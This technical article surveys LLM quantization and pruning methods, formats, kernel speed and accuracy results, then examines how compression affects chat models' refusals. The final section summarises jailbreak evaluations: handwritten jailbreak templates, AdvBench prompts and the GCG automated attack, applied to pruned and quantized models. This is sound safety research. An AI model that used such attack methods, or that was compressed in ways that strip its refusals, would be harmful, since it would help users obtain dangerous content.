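Rescaling alone is usually not enough to quantize activations to 4 bits. Many newer methods rotate the activations first, which spreads an outlier over many positions. For example, a rotation can turn the four activations (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), halving the maximum. These methods also apply a matching rotation to the weights, so the output stays the same before rounding. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, finds that nearly every competitive research method for 4-bit activations starts with a transformation of this kind.

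### What fewer bits save on a GPU

A GPU can't directly multiply a 4-bit integer by a 16-bit activation, so the kernel first has to expand each weight to 16 bits. Weight-only quantization therefore reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) points out that a program loses this benefit if it writes the expanded weights back to memory, because it then has to read 16 bits per weight.

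Marlin, a widely used kernel, expands the weights in registers, the small storage next to the arithmetic units, and uses them immediately. To convert them quickly, it places each 4-bit integer $q$ in the lowest bits of the 16-bit pattern for 1024. Those bits count in units of one, so the result is $1024 + q$, and subtracting a constant gives the weight's integer.

Weight quantization speeds up generation most when the model serves one user at a time. Frantar and colleagues ran a 3-bit OPT-175B on two A6000 GPUs at 130 milliseconds per token, compared with 589 milliseconds for the 16-bit model, which needed eight. On the A100, which has faster memory, the speedup was about 3.25 times instead of 4.5. In *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights generated text only about 10% more slowly than a 4-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights.

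The speedup disappears when the GPU reads each weight once for many users. An A100 can read about 2 trillion bytes and do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and each weight needs two operations per user. Reading a 16-bit weight therefore takes as long as the arithmetic for about 156 users. Reading a 4-bit weight takes a quarter of that time, as long as the arithmetic for about 39 users. The speedup should start to shrink at around 39 users and be gone by about 156.

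In measurements, the speedup from weight-only quantization generally shrinks as the batch grows. According to *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025), Marlin's developers report close to the ideal fourfold speedup for batches of up to 16 to 32. *1-Bit Wonder* found a smaller advantage at a batch of 64 and none at 256. The speedup also depends on the kernel. In *LMDeploy Accelerates Mixed-Precision LLM Inference with TurboMind* (2025), one 4-bit kernel still matched 16-bit multiplication at a batch of 64, while Marlin was up to 20.3% slower. A long prompt acts like a large batch, so weight-only quantization does little to speed up prompt processing.

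Speeding up the arithmetic itself requires a chip that can multiply the low-precision numbers directly, which usually means quantizing the activations too. An A100 multiplies 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit rate, and Xiao and colleagues measured speedups of up to 1.56 times for whole models with 8-bit weights and activations. Other operations, such as normalization, stayed at 16 bits.

Support for 4-bit arithmetic varies between chip generations. Jokar notes that NVIDIA's Ampere tensor cores can multiply 4-bit integers (INT4). Ada's can too, but those in Hopper, the generation of the H100, cannot. NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's CDNA4 chips multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers instead. An H100 can still run an INT4 model, but it must first expand the weights to more bits.

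NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that, compared with 16-bit arithmetic, Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300, while its 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast on both. These are peak rates, so whole models gain less.

### The formats in use in late 2026

INT8 and INT4 store weights as evenly spaced integers, as in the worked row. FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats, whose values lie closer together near zero. The usual FP8 format for weights, E4M3, has a sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and its largest value is 448. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) describes FP8 quantization as nearly lossless.

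FP4 has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. It can represent only

$$0,\ \pm0.5,\ \pm1,\ \pm1.5,\ \pm2,\ \pm3,\ \pm4,\ \pm6.$$

Such a narrow range works only if each small block of weights has its own scale. MXFP4, an open standard, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. NVFP4, from NVIDIA, uses blocks of 16, with an FP8 scale for each block and a 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

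| Format | Weights per scale | Scale | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT4, common server version | 128 | 16-bit | 4.125 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 8-bit, powers of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8-bit floating-point | 4.5 |
| Q4_0, for local use | 32 | 16-bit | 4.5 |

Whole models shrink less than the last column suggests, because engineers often leave the embeddings at 16 bits. With INT4 in groups of 128, the layers of Llama-3.1-8B shrink by a factor of 3.9, but the whole model shrinks by a factor of only 2.8, to about 5.7 GB.

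The error in the example row depends on the scale. If 0.9 is the largest weight in the whole matrix, NVFP4 can use a scale of 0.15, which maps 0.9 to 6. The sixth weight becomes −0.225 and the row's error is 0.024, compared with 0.063 for INT4. The closest MXFP4 scales are 0.125 and 0.25. A scale of 0.125 clips the largest weight to 0.75 and gives an error of 0.041. With 0.25, every weight fits, but the grid is coarser and its top value goes unused, so the error is 0.068.

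NVIDIA's pretraining paper cites evidence that rounding up MXFP4 scales works better, the opposite of the result on this row. *Bridging the Gap* found that power-of-two scales can significantly reduce accuracy.

A chip without FP4 arithmetic can still store weights this way and expand them, as with INT4. Even Blackwell doesn't gain speed from 4-bit arithmetic unless the activations are 4-bit too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, compares both options and reports that using 4-bit activations lowered the average score on three benchmarks by 0.74 points. The team accepted the loss for the speed.

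For local use, the main choices are GGUF and MLX. GGUF is a container that can hold many kinds of quantized weights, including Q4_0. GGUF files run in llama.cpp and in applications built on it, such as Ollama and LM Studio. MLX is for Apple's chips. One hobby-scale project, *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026), used a format related to Q4_0, with the same grid of −7 to 7 as the worked row.

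### Which chat models ship in these formats

Some developers now publish quantized weights themselves. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking with INT4 weights. DeepSeek-V3 came in FP8. K2-Horizon's developers offer FP8, NVFP4, GGUF and MLX versions.

Other companies and volunteers quantize many models after release. *QUASAR* (2026), a study of training for low precision, lists the following files among those it tested:

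| Model | Publisher of the quantized version | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Red Hat | INT4, made with GPTQ |
| Qwen3.5-4B | cyankiwi | INT4, made with AWQ |
| Qwen3.5-4B | cosmicproc | NVFP4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | bartowski | GGUF |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B, from Meta | NVIDIA | NVFP4, FP8 and 16-bit layers |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B, from Meta | Red Hat | NVFP4, made with GPTQ |

A label such as "4-bit" doesn't specify the precision of every layer, the quantization method or the group size. NVIDIA quantized Muse-Glimmer-30B with a tool that picks the precision of each layer within a budget of 5.5 bits per weight. The 4-bit MLX release of one K2-Horizon model stores its expert blocks (alternative MLPs, of which the model uses a few per token) at 4 bits, but its attention matrices and embeddings at 8. The two INT4 versions of Qwen3.5-4B use different methods and group sizes, with 128 weights per scale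 in Red Hat's and 32 in cyankiwi's. The result of a refusal test on one 4-bit file may therefore not hold for another file made from the same model.

Jokar finds that the large mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 use none of the rescaling or rotation that most research methods start with. Their developers instead rely on quantizing weights in small groups, keeping sensitive parts at higher precision and, in some cases, training.

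### Training with quantization in the loop

GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant are post-training methods, which quantize a finished model in minutes or hours. Quantization-aware training (QAT) instead lets the model adapt to the rounding. Training keeps a high-precision copy of the weights and computes each answer with the rounded version:

$$\hat w = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat w}$$

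$L$ is the training loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The approximation on the right is necessary because a tiny change in $w$ usually leaves $\hat w$ unchanged, so the true derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to improve the weights. This workaround, called the straight-through estimator, computes the update as if rounding had done nothing and applies it to the high-precision copy.

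Small updates can then add up until a weight rounds to the next grid point. In the example row, the sixth weight is −0.2 and rounds to −2 steps. The boundary with −1 step lies at −0.193, so once the updates raise the weight by a little over 0.007, the model computes with −0.129 instead of −0.257. GPTQ can also move a weight across a boundary, but only to reduce the error in one layer's output, while QAT does so to improve the whole model's predictions.

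Developers often run QAT last. *MobileMoE* (2026) trains its small models in four stages: two on general text, then instruction tuning, then QAT with INT4 weights in groups of 32 and INT8 activations. QAT starts at the same low learning rate as instruction tuning, so it changes the weights gently. Google also offers models trained with QAT for INT4, including Q4_0 versions for llama.cpp, but it has not published its recipe.

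Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, note that quantization-aware training typically gives higher accuracy than post-training quantization, but that many users can't train a model further. Distillation makes this training more practical for people who didn't develop the model, because the original model supplies the targets. YoozLabs used this method on Qwen3.5-4B and published the result as a GGUF file. The training prompts also matter for a chat model's safety, because if they contain no harmful requests, nothing in this stage directly teaches the quantized model to copy the original's refusals.

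NVIDIA pretrained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of its matrix multiplications in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for a model trained in FP8. The team kept about 16% of the linear layers at 16 bits because training failed when all of them used FP4. They also ran the final tests at 16 bits, so the score is evidence that 4-bit training works, but it is little evidence of how well the finished model would perform with 4-bit weights.

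## Accuracy, speed and memory measured on the same models

The speeds and scores given so far come from different GPUs, programs and models, so the methods are hard to rank. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad and colleagues ran the same tests on seven methods, mainly using the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

### The methods and the scoring

Wanda and SparseGPT each removed half the weights, once unstructured and once in a 2:4 pattern. AWQ and GPTQ stored the weights in 4 bits, and SmoothQuant used 8 bits for both weights and activations. Minitron and Low-Rank Clone built a smaller model and distilled the original into it. The main comparison tested Minitron only on Llama and Low-Rank Clone only on Qwen. The team did not test layer pruning without retraining, so the only model with layers removed was one of the two Minitron versions.

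For each ability, the team calculated the share of the dense model's score that the compressed model retained on each test, then averaged those shares. This average can make a badly damaged model look better than it is, so the raw scores are a better guide. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, Llama retained 6% of its score on GSM8K (grade-school maths), 13% on MATH-500 (harder maths) and 74% on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), which gave it an average of 31% for reasoning. But GPQA-Diamond offers four answers per question, and the dense model got only a third of the questions right, so random guessing would have given a retained score of 75%.

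### Speed on an H100

The team measured throughput (tokens processed per second) and latency (the time to complete a request) in vLLM. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Version | Tokens per second | Compared with dense | Latency (ms) | File size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 41,498 | 1.00 | 955 | 14.96 |
| Wanda, unstructured 50% | 42,337 | 1.02 | 938 | 14.96 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 71,194 | 1.72 | 588 | 14.96 |
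| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 38,150 | 0.92 | 661 | 5.40 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 41,562 | 1.00 | 730 | 5.40 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 55,109 | 1.33 | 717 | 8.50 |
| Minitron-Depth | 78,606 | 1.89 | 548 | 8.46 |
| Minitron-Width | 68,595 | 1.65 | 664 | 8.50 |

*Sizes are in units of $2^{30}$ bytes. SparseGPT's speeds were within 2% of Wanda's.*

With 1,024-token prompts and 16-token answers, throughput here is almost entirely a measure of prompt processing, and most of the results follow from that.

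Unstructured pruning barely increased speed because the tensor cores still multiplied by the scattered zeros. With 2:4 sparsity, the tensor cores skipped half the multiplications in the pruned matrices, and the model's speedup came fairly close to the twofold limit. AWQ and GPTQ don't reduce arithmetic, and expanding their weights takes extra work, so AWQ ran slightly slower than the dense model. SmoothQuant increased speed because the GPU multiplies 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones.

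Minitron-Depth has 16 layers instead of the dense model's 32. A forward pass takes 1.92 trillion operations in the dense model, 1.86 times as many as the 1.03 trillion in Minitron-Depth, and Minitron-Depth ran 1.89 times as fast. Minitron-Width needs about as many operations as Minitron-Depth but was slower. It keeps all 32 layers and makes each one narrower, so the GPU has to run as many steps in sequence as it does for the dense model, on smaller matrices.

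Smaller weights can explain only part of the latency reductions from AWQ and GPTQ. An H100 can read all of Llama's 16-bit weights in about 5 milliseconds, or roughly 80 milliseconds over 16 generated tokens, so shrinking the weights could save at most that much. Latency fell by 294 milliseconds with AWQ and 225 with GPTQ, so most of the reduction must come from the software. AWQ and GPTQ store the same number of bits, and von Rad and colleagues attribute the latency gap between them to different kernels.

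Memory traffic matters most for long answers to a single user, so the 4-bit models, whose files are 36% of the dense size, would probably rank higher.

### Why the 2:4 models show no memory saving

All the pruned models have the same file size and peak GPU memory (20.39 GB) as the dense one. For the 2:4 models, that memory figure can't apply to the speed test. They ran 1.7 times as fast there using sparse tensor cores, which work on a compact format, so the GPU must have held the weights in that format.

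The memory figures come from a separate run that measured perplexity on 4,096-token passages. The software in that run probably loaded the pruned models' zeros as ordinary 16-bit numbers. *LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison of compression methods, also lists pruned models at their full dense size, because the zeroed weights still have to be stored. SmoothQuant seems to have had a similar problem in *UNICOMP*. Its file is little more than half the dense size, but it used 20.30 GB of GPU memory, almost as much as the dense model did.

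The compact format would shrink the pruned matrices to 56% of their original size and leave the embeddings unchanged, so a 2:4 Llama-3.1-8B would take about 9.3 GB in the table's units. Unstructured pruning with a bitmap would give the same size.

Software support also affects the speedup. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found a speedup for 2:4 models only in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own program, and none in vLLM. Von Rad and colleagues got their speedup in a later version of vLLM, but only for models they had compressed with its companion tool, LLM Compressor. Developers have since removed sparse compression from that tool, so repeating the result may require the older versions.

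### Mathematics scores

The accuracy results differ much more than the speeds:

| Version | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.80 | 30.20 | 86.66 | 75.60 |
| Wanda, unstructured 50% | 19.48 | 7.60 | 75.82 | 42.60 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured 50% | 36.92 | 8.40 | 74.91 | 43.20 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 4.40 | 3.80 | 39.42 | 9.20 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 9.33 | 2.40 | 41.93 | 6.80 |
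| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 73.31 | 22.00 | 86.58 | 72.20 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 71.57 | 19.80 | 86.58 | 72.60 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 73.11 | 24.04 | 85.76 | 74.03 |
| Minitron-Depth | 29.95 | 5.60 | – | – |
| Minitron-Width | 51.63 | 12.40 | – | – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – | – | 64.29 | 15.80 |

*Percentage of problems solved.*

The 2:4 pattern, the faster form of pruning, reduced maths accuracy far more than unstructured pruning did at the same sparsity, on both models and with both methods. Llama lost almost all of its maths accuracy with 2:4 pruning.

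Quantization did best throughout, but it still reduced accuracy. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so AWQ's loss of 3.5 points on Llama is only just distinguishable from noise. On MATH-500, though, Llama lost more than a quarter of its score with AWQ and about a third with GPTQ. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors accumulate over long chains of reasoning.

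Qwen tolerated pruning much better than Llama. With Wanda's unstructured pruning, it retained 87% of its GSM8K score, compared with Llama's 25%. But GSM8K is easy for Qwen, and testing on it alone would seriously underestimate the damage. The same pruned model retained only 56% of its MATH-500 score. It's unclear why the two models differ so much, and the main comparison includes only these two, so their results may not hold for other models.

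At 50% sparsity, Llama solved nearly twice as many GSM8K problems when pruned with SparseGPT as when pruned with Wanda, although early perplexity tests had suggested that the two methods were interchangeable. The choice of method made no real difference on Qwen. SparseGPT takes only a few minutes longer to run, so an engineer pruning a new model has little reason not to use it.

### Larger and smaller models

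Von Rad and colleagues also tested GSM8K on Qwen3 models of several sizes, with unstructured pruning at 50% and 4-bit weights:

| Version | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 41.3 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| Wanda | 4.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 63.0 | 79.0 |
| SparseGPT | 2.7 | 17.9 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 78.4 |
| GPTQ | 34.2 | 49.7 | 81.2 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| AWQ | 30.1 | 67.8 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.5 |

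Pruning half the weights made the two smallest models unusable and lowered the 14B model's score by about an eighth. Quantizing weights to 4 bits can also lower small models' scores. GPTQ reduced the 1.7B model's score from 69% to 50%, while AWQ barely changed it, so the choice of quantization method matters more at that size.

The pattern does not seem to hold at 32B. The dense model scored 71.72, below the 4B model. The Wanda version scored 72.55, above GPTQ (64.97) and AWQ (55.72), while the SparseGPT version scored 0.84. The SparseGPT score is hard to believe, since the Qwen3-32B that Lee and colleagues pruned to 2:4 with SparseGPT still averaged 60.3 on their four tests. A problem with answer formats or settings seems more likely than a real collapse in accuracy.

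Quantization also did worse than pruning on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Perplexity rose from 6.09 to 6.23 after pruning with Wanda, compared with 8.10 after quantization with GPTQ and 8.70 with AWQ. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that the quantization methods are poorly adapted to such models. Several developers now ship mixture-of-experts models with 4-bit weights, so the problem seems to be with those methods as the team applied them rather than with 4-bit storage in general.

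### Why facts survive better than reasoning

Qwen, pruned to 2:4 sparsity with Wanda, retained 83% of its original score on tests of factual knowledge and common sense, but only 45% on GSM8K and 12% on MATH-500. The other pruned and distilled models show the same imbalance, which von Rad and colleagues call a knowledge bias.

Part of the difference between the knowledge and maths results comes from how the tests work. On MMLU and similar tests, the software takes the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, so a damaged model still scores a point if the right answer comes out slightly ahead. On GSM8K the model has to write out a solution, and one wrong digit can spoil it. Guessing also helps more on the knowledge tests. A model that answered at random would retain about 43% on the five tests that make up Llama's knowledge score, but close to nothing on maths problems with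 open answers. Wanda's 2:4 Llama retained 61% on the knowledge tests, only about 18 percentage points more than random guessing would.

Von Rad and colleagues offer another explanation. Researchers usually judge compression methods by perplexity and tests like MMLU, so the field may have selected methods that preserve performance on those measures. Wanda's formula doesn't refer to MMLU, so this selection would have to happen when researchers choose which methods to publish and use.

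The team also tested whether the bias depends on which part of the model is pruned. They pruned only Llama's attention blocks, only its MLPs, only the first half of its layers or only the second half, each time removing 9.62% of the weights overall. The models retained at least 92.9% of their knowledge scores but only 10% to 21% of their reasoning scores. This conflicts with the main results, in which Llama retained 40% to 48% of its reasoning scores after losing 50% of the weights throughout the model. The reasoning scores are also lower than the 25% a model would retain by guessing on GPQA-Diamond and failing every maths problem. Something other than pruning probably affected this experiment, so it is weak evidence about where reasoning is stored.

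Von Rad and colleagues probably reused the Llama knowledge scores in *UNICOMP* from a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues. The scores for the dense model, both pruning methods and both quantization methods (GPTQ and AWQ) match to the second decimal place on all six tests the papers share, which would not happen in two independent experiments. But Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, and their GPTQ and AWQ versions used 8 bits, while *UNICOMP* labels them 4-bit. If the scores were reused, the 99.8% and 99.9% of knowledge that Llama supposedly retains with 4-bit weights are really results for 8 bits. Qwen is not in the older paper and retained about 99% with 4-bit weights, so the general finding probably holds.

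Pruned models also lose more knowledge in other languages than in English. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Llama retained 84% of its English score, 78% of its French score and 67% of its Hindi score after unstructured pruning with Wanda.

### What better calibration recovers

Calibrating SparseGPT on maths and science questions instead of web pages raised the pruned Llama's GSM8K score from 36.9% to 55%, recovering 45% of what the model had lost. Qwen recovered 44% of its much smaller loss on GSM8K, and its MATH-500 score rose from 43.2% to 59.0%. The pruned Llama's MATH-500 score rose only from 8.4% to 12.0%.

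Changing the calibration data takes no extra work, since the engineer has to calibrate on something anyway. But the new data came from the training sets of GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions), and the team tested the models on the same kinds of questions, so the gain on unfamiliar reasoning problems may be smaller.

The change in calibration data also lowered Qwen's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 75.4% to 71.1%. With AWQ quantization, the same change lowered the HellaSwag score far more, from 79.6% to 54.7%, and brought no consistent gain in maths, so calibration data that helps a pruned model can harm a quantized one.

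### Minitron and the cost of distillation

Minitron-Depth is the fastest model in the table, but it is not typical of layer pruning. It required a large training run, whereas ordinary layer pruning takes minutes.

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) didn't have Meta's training data, and they report in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* that the original Llama was a poor teacher on other text. So they first trained the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of their own data, which they call teacher correction. Then they cut the model down to 4.5 billion parameters in two ways. Minitron-Depth lost 16 of the 32 layers. Minitron-Width kept every layer, but its residual stream shrank from 4,096 dimensions to 3,072 and the hidden layer of each MLP from 14,336 to 9,216. Finally, they distilled the teacher into each student on 94 billion tokens.

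The layers were chosen by trial removal. Removing the 16 that looked least important when tested one at a time reduced accuracy to chance on WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question. Removing one continuous block instead left accuracy at 59.5%, even though the scattered removals had given a lower loss on ordinary text. This is another case where the best choice for text prediction was worse on a task.

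The training ran on 32 machines with eight H100s each. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that the whole process took 140 hours for Minitron-Depth, or about 36,000 GPU-hours. Wanda took 41 seconds on the same Llama model. The Minitron-Depth estimate relies on an assumed training speed and could easily be off by a factor of two, but that error would be small compared with the difference between the two methods.

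The comparison with the dense model is also unfair to Minitron. Sreenivas and colleagues released only base models, without instruction tuning, while *UNICOMP* generally uses instruction-tuned ones. Von Rad and colleagues therefore probably compared Minitron base models with Meta's finished chat model. Sreenivas and colleagues give GSM8K scores for both stages:

| Stage | Minitron-Depth | Minitron-Width | Dense Llama-3.1-8B |
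|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.8 | 41.2 | 48.6 |
| After instruction tuning | 71.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 |

After tuning that included maths and code, Minitron-Width scored within about four points of the dense chat model. The low *UNICOMP* scores for following instructions (14.0% for Minitron-Depth and 12.7% for Minitron-Width, against 28.3% for the dense model) are probably also due more to the lack of tuning than to the pruning.

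However, this requires the right kind of tuning. When Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the released Minitron-Depth, it reached only 23.9% on GSM8K. They caution that Minitron is not directly comparable to their own experiments because the layer selection, data and later training all differ.

Minitron-Width scored higher on GSM8K than Minitron-Depth at both stages and in both papers, with the same number of parameters and the same amount of distillation. This is fairly good evidence that removing whole layers hurts maths more than narrowing every layer. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), which introduced Minitron, recommends narrowing over layer removal for models of up to 15 billion parameters. However, Sreenivas and colleagues measured a larger average speedup in TensorRT-LLM for Minitron-Depth (2.7 times) than for Minitron-Width (1.8 times). Halving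 the number of layers can't explain a 2.7-times speedup by itself, so part of it may come from using the freed memory for larger batches.

Low-Rank Clone needs fewer training tokens, about 20 billion. Its Qwen student kept 92% of the original model's knowledge score but only 21% of the original's MATH-500 score.

### Comparing at equal size

Storing all the weights in 4 bits compresses a model more than removing half of them. The 4-bit Llama takes 5.4 GB, while a Llama with half its weights removed takes about 9.3 GB even in a compact format. The quantized model closest in size to the pruned ones is the 8-bit SmoothQuant version, at 8.5 GB. It solved 73% of the GSM8K problems, while the best pruned version solved 37%, or 55% with maths calibration.

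To make a pruned model's file as small as the 4-bit one, an engineer would have to remove about 80% of the weights in each matrix, using a bitmap to record the positions of the rest. Models with this many parameters are already useless at 70% unless they get further training.

Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning vs Quantization*, had already made the comparison at equal size. They matched 50% sparsity with 8-bit weights and 75% sparsity with 4-bit weights, and they ignored the space needed to record positions, which favours pruning. They measured the damage as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

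$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{mean of } w^2}{\text{mean of } (w - \hat w)^2}$$

$w$ is the original weight and $\hat w$ the compressed one, and a higher number means less damage. For weights that follow a bell curve, as most roughly do, 4-bit rounding gives 19.1 dB and removing the smallest 75% of weights gives 5.6 dB. These correspond to a squared error of about 1.2% of the squared weights for rounding and 28% for pruning. Removing only the smallest 50% still leaves an error of about 7%, so 4-bit rounding does less damage than 50% pruning and takes half the space.

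A few very large weights in a matrix can make pruning work better than quantization, because they stretch the grid that quantization rounds to. Kuzmin and colleagues found that pruning could outperform quantization on such matrices at very high compression, equivalent to 2 or 3 bits per weight.

A better algorithm might have reversed the result, so they also computed limits on how well any algorithm could do. They solved the pruning problem exactly for small slices of ten layers and calculated the lowest error that any rounding could reach. Quantization still mostly did better at moderate compression. It also did better in most cases after they fine-tuned nine complete models.

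Nearly all of this evidence comes from image models, and the method used was magnitude pruning, which works badly on large language models. Wanda and SparseGPT narrow the gap, but the *UNICOMP* results suggest they don't close it.

### Pruning and quantizing the same model

An engineer can also combine pruning and quantization, as *Deep Compression* (2015) did early on with AlexNet, an image classifier. Either method alone began to reduce accuracy once the network was below 8% of its original size, but the combination could shrink it further before accuracy fell. Pruning had cut the network from 60 million weights to 6.7 million, and quantization worked as well on the remaining weights as on the full set. The paper attributes this to fewer weights having to share the same number of allowed values.

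Chat models can't lose 89% of their weights as AlexNet can, so the realistic combination is 50% sparsity with 4-bit weights. This takes 3 bits per original weight, the same as keeping every weight and rounding it to 3 bits. In the bell-curve calculation, rounding has an error of about 4%, compared with at least 7% for the combination. But Frantar and Alistarh found that the combination had lower perplexity on OPT-175B. The calculation leaves out SparseGPT's adjustments, and very large models tolerate pruning well.

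Combining pruning with quantization is less promising for smaller chat models. SparseGPT alone halved Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score, while 4-bit AWQ lowered it by less than 5% and made the file smaller than 50% pruning could. For a model like this, adding sparsity makes sense mainly to speed up arithmetic, and at lower levels, such as the 25% of MLP weights that Lee and colleagues removed with SpenseGPT.

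## What happens to refusals and jailbreak resistance

Researchers have tested refusals in compressed models far less often than accuracy, and their results partly conflict. The evidence is clearest for harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Chat models refuse fewer of these after heavy pruning, and 2:4 sparsity can reduce refusals much more than unstructured pruning does, while 4-bit quantization has little effect. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker and includes one well-known claim that pruning makes models safer.

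### Light pruning of Llama-2

That claim comes from Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*. They pruned three 7-billion-parameter chat models with Wanda: Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They wrote 225 harmful tasks in five categories, such as cybercrime and hate speech, and put each task into ten jailbreak templates, which gave 2,250 prompts.

Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention blocks, to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. Llama-2 Chat refused more of the prompts as sparsity rose to 20%, but at 30% it refused fewer than the dense model did. They report an average improvement of 8.5% across the five categories. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which refused the least before pruning, barely changed.

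Llama-2 Chat was the only one of the three models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training. Hasan and colleagues conclude that light pruning helps models that already have enough safety training. That may be right, but the three models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish it.

Hasan and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on hand-labelled answers, to sort the responses into refusals, failed attempts and successful answers. Their scoring was stricter than in many jailbreak studies because they counted failed attempts as jailbreaks too, so a pruned model couldn't look safer just by becoming worse at harmful tasks. But they didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, and a model that refused more requests of every kind would have produced the same result.

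The pruning was also very light. Attention blocks hold about a third of the layer weights in Llama-2-7B, so pruning them to 20% sparsity removes only about 7% of the layer weights. Hasan and colleagues also tried pruning only the MLPs and pruning every layer, but they focused on attention because it gave the largest safety gain. Their main result is therefore the most favourable of the three, and it is weak evidence about models that have lost half their weights.

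The gain almost vanished for requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, placed in the same ten templates. The dense Llama-2 Chat model refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, compared with 5,706 at 20% sparsity and 5,695 at 30%. These differences are probably noise. They don't contradict the main result, because the dense model already refused 99.6% of the prompts and had almost no room to improve.

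Hasan and colleagues also ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request. They tried it on ten AdvBench requests:

| Attention sparsity | Successful attacks out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Dense | 4 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 40% | 4 |

They report the drop at 30% sparsity as statistically significant (p = 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives p ≈ 0.09, and 30% was one of four sparsity levels they compared with the dense model. They suggest that resistance to automated attacks peaks at a higher sparsity than resistance to handwritten jailbreaks because automated attacks are stronger, but chance variation at 30% would explain the results equally well.

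### Retained safety in *UNICOMP*

Von Rad and colleagues tested the safety of newer models under heavier compression, using the same versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B as in their accuracy comparison. Their safety score is the average of three retained scores: one for jailbreak prompts, one for plain harmful requests ("misuse") and one for XSTest, the over-refusal test.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
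|---|---|---|
| Wanda, unstructured 50% | 100.67 | 76.67 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 95.70 | 89.28 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured 50% | 100.93 | 78.32 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99.06 | 92.29 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 98.03 | 93.13 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 84.42 | 86.82 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 101.90 | 96.33 |
| Minitron-Depth | 86.36 | – |
| Minitron-Width | 84.18 | – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – | 71.86 |

On Llama, unstructured pruning doesn't seem to harm safety, while the 2:4 pattern seems to harm it slightly. On Qwen, unstructured pruning is more harmful than the 2:4 pattern and appears to reduce safety by almost a quarter. GPTQ scores well below AWQ on both models.

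These averages are hard to interpret because the three tests pull in different directions. The XSTest figure raises the average when it goes up, so it is presumably the share of harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse. On that reading, a version of Llama that never refused anything would lose all its credit for jailbreaks and misuse but gain on XSTest, and it would still score 58. One that refused everything would score 77. The separate results are more informative:

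| Version | Llama, jailbreak | Llama, misuse | Llama, XSTest | Qwen, jailbreak | Qwen, misuse | Qwen, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.97 | 86.97 | 57.0 | 86.97 | 90.97 | 54.0 |
| Wanda, unstructured 50% | 90.97 | 77.85 | 61.5 | 35.00 | 85.86 | 51.5 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 90.97 | 59.54 | 65.0 | 81.94 | 83.82 | 44.0 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured 50% | 87.14 | 80.07 | 63.0 | 35.00 | 81.94 | 56.5 |
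| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 90.97 | 68.31 | 65.0 | 81.94 | 79.39 | 51.5 |
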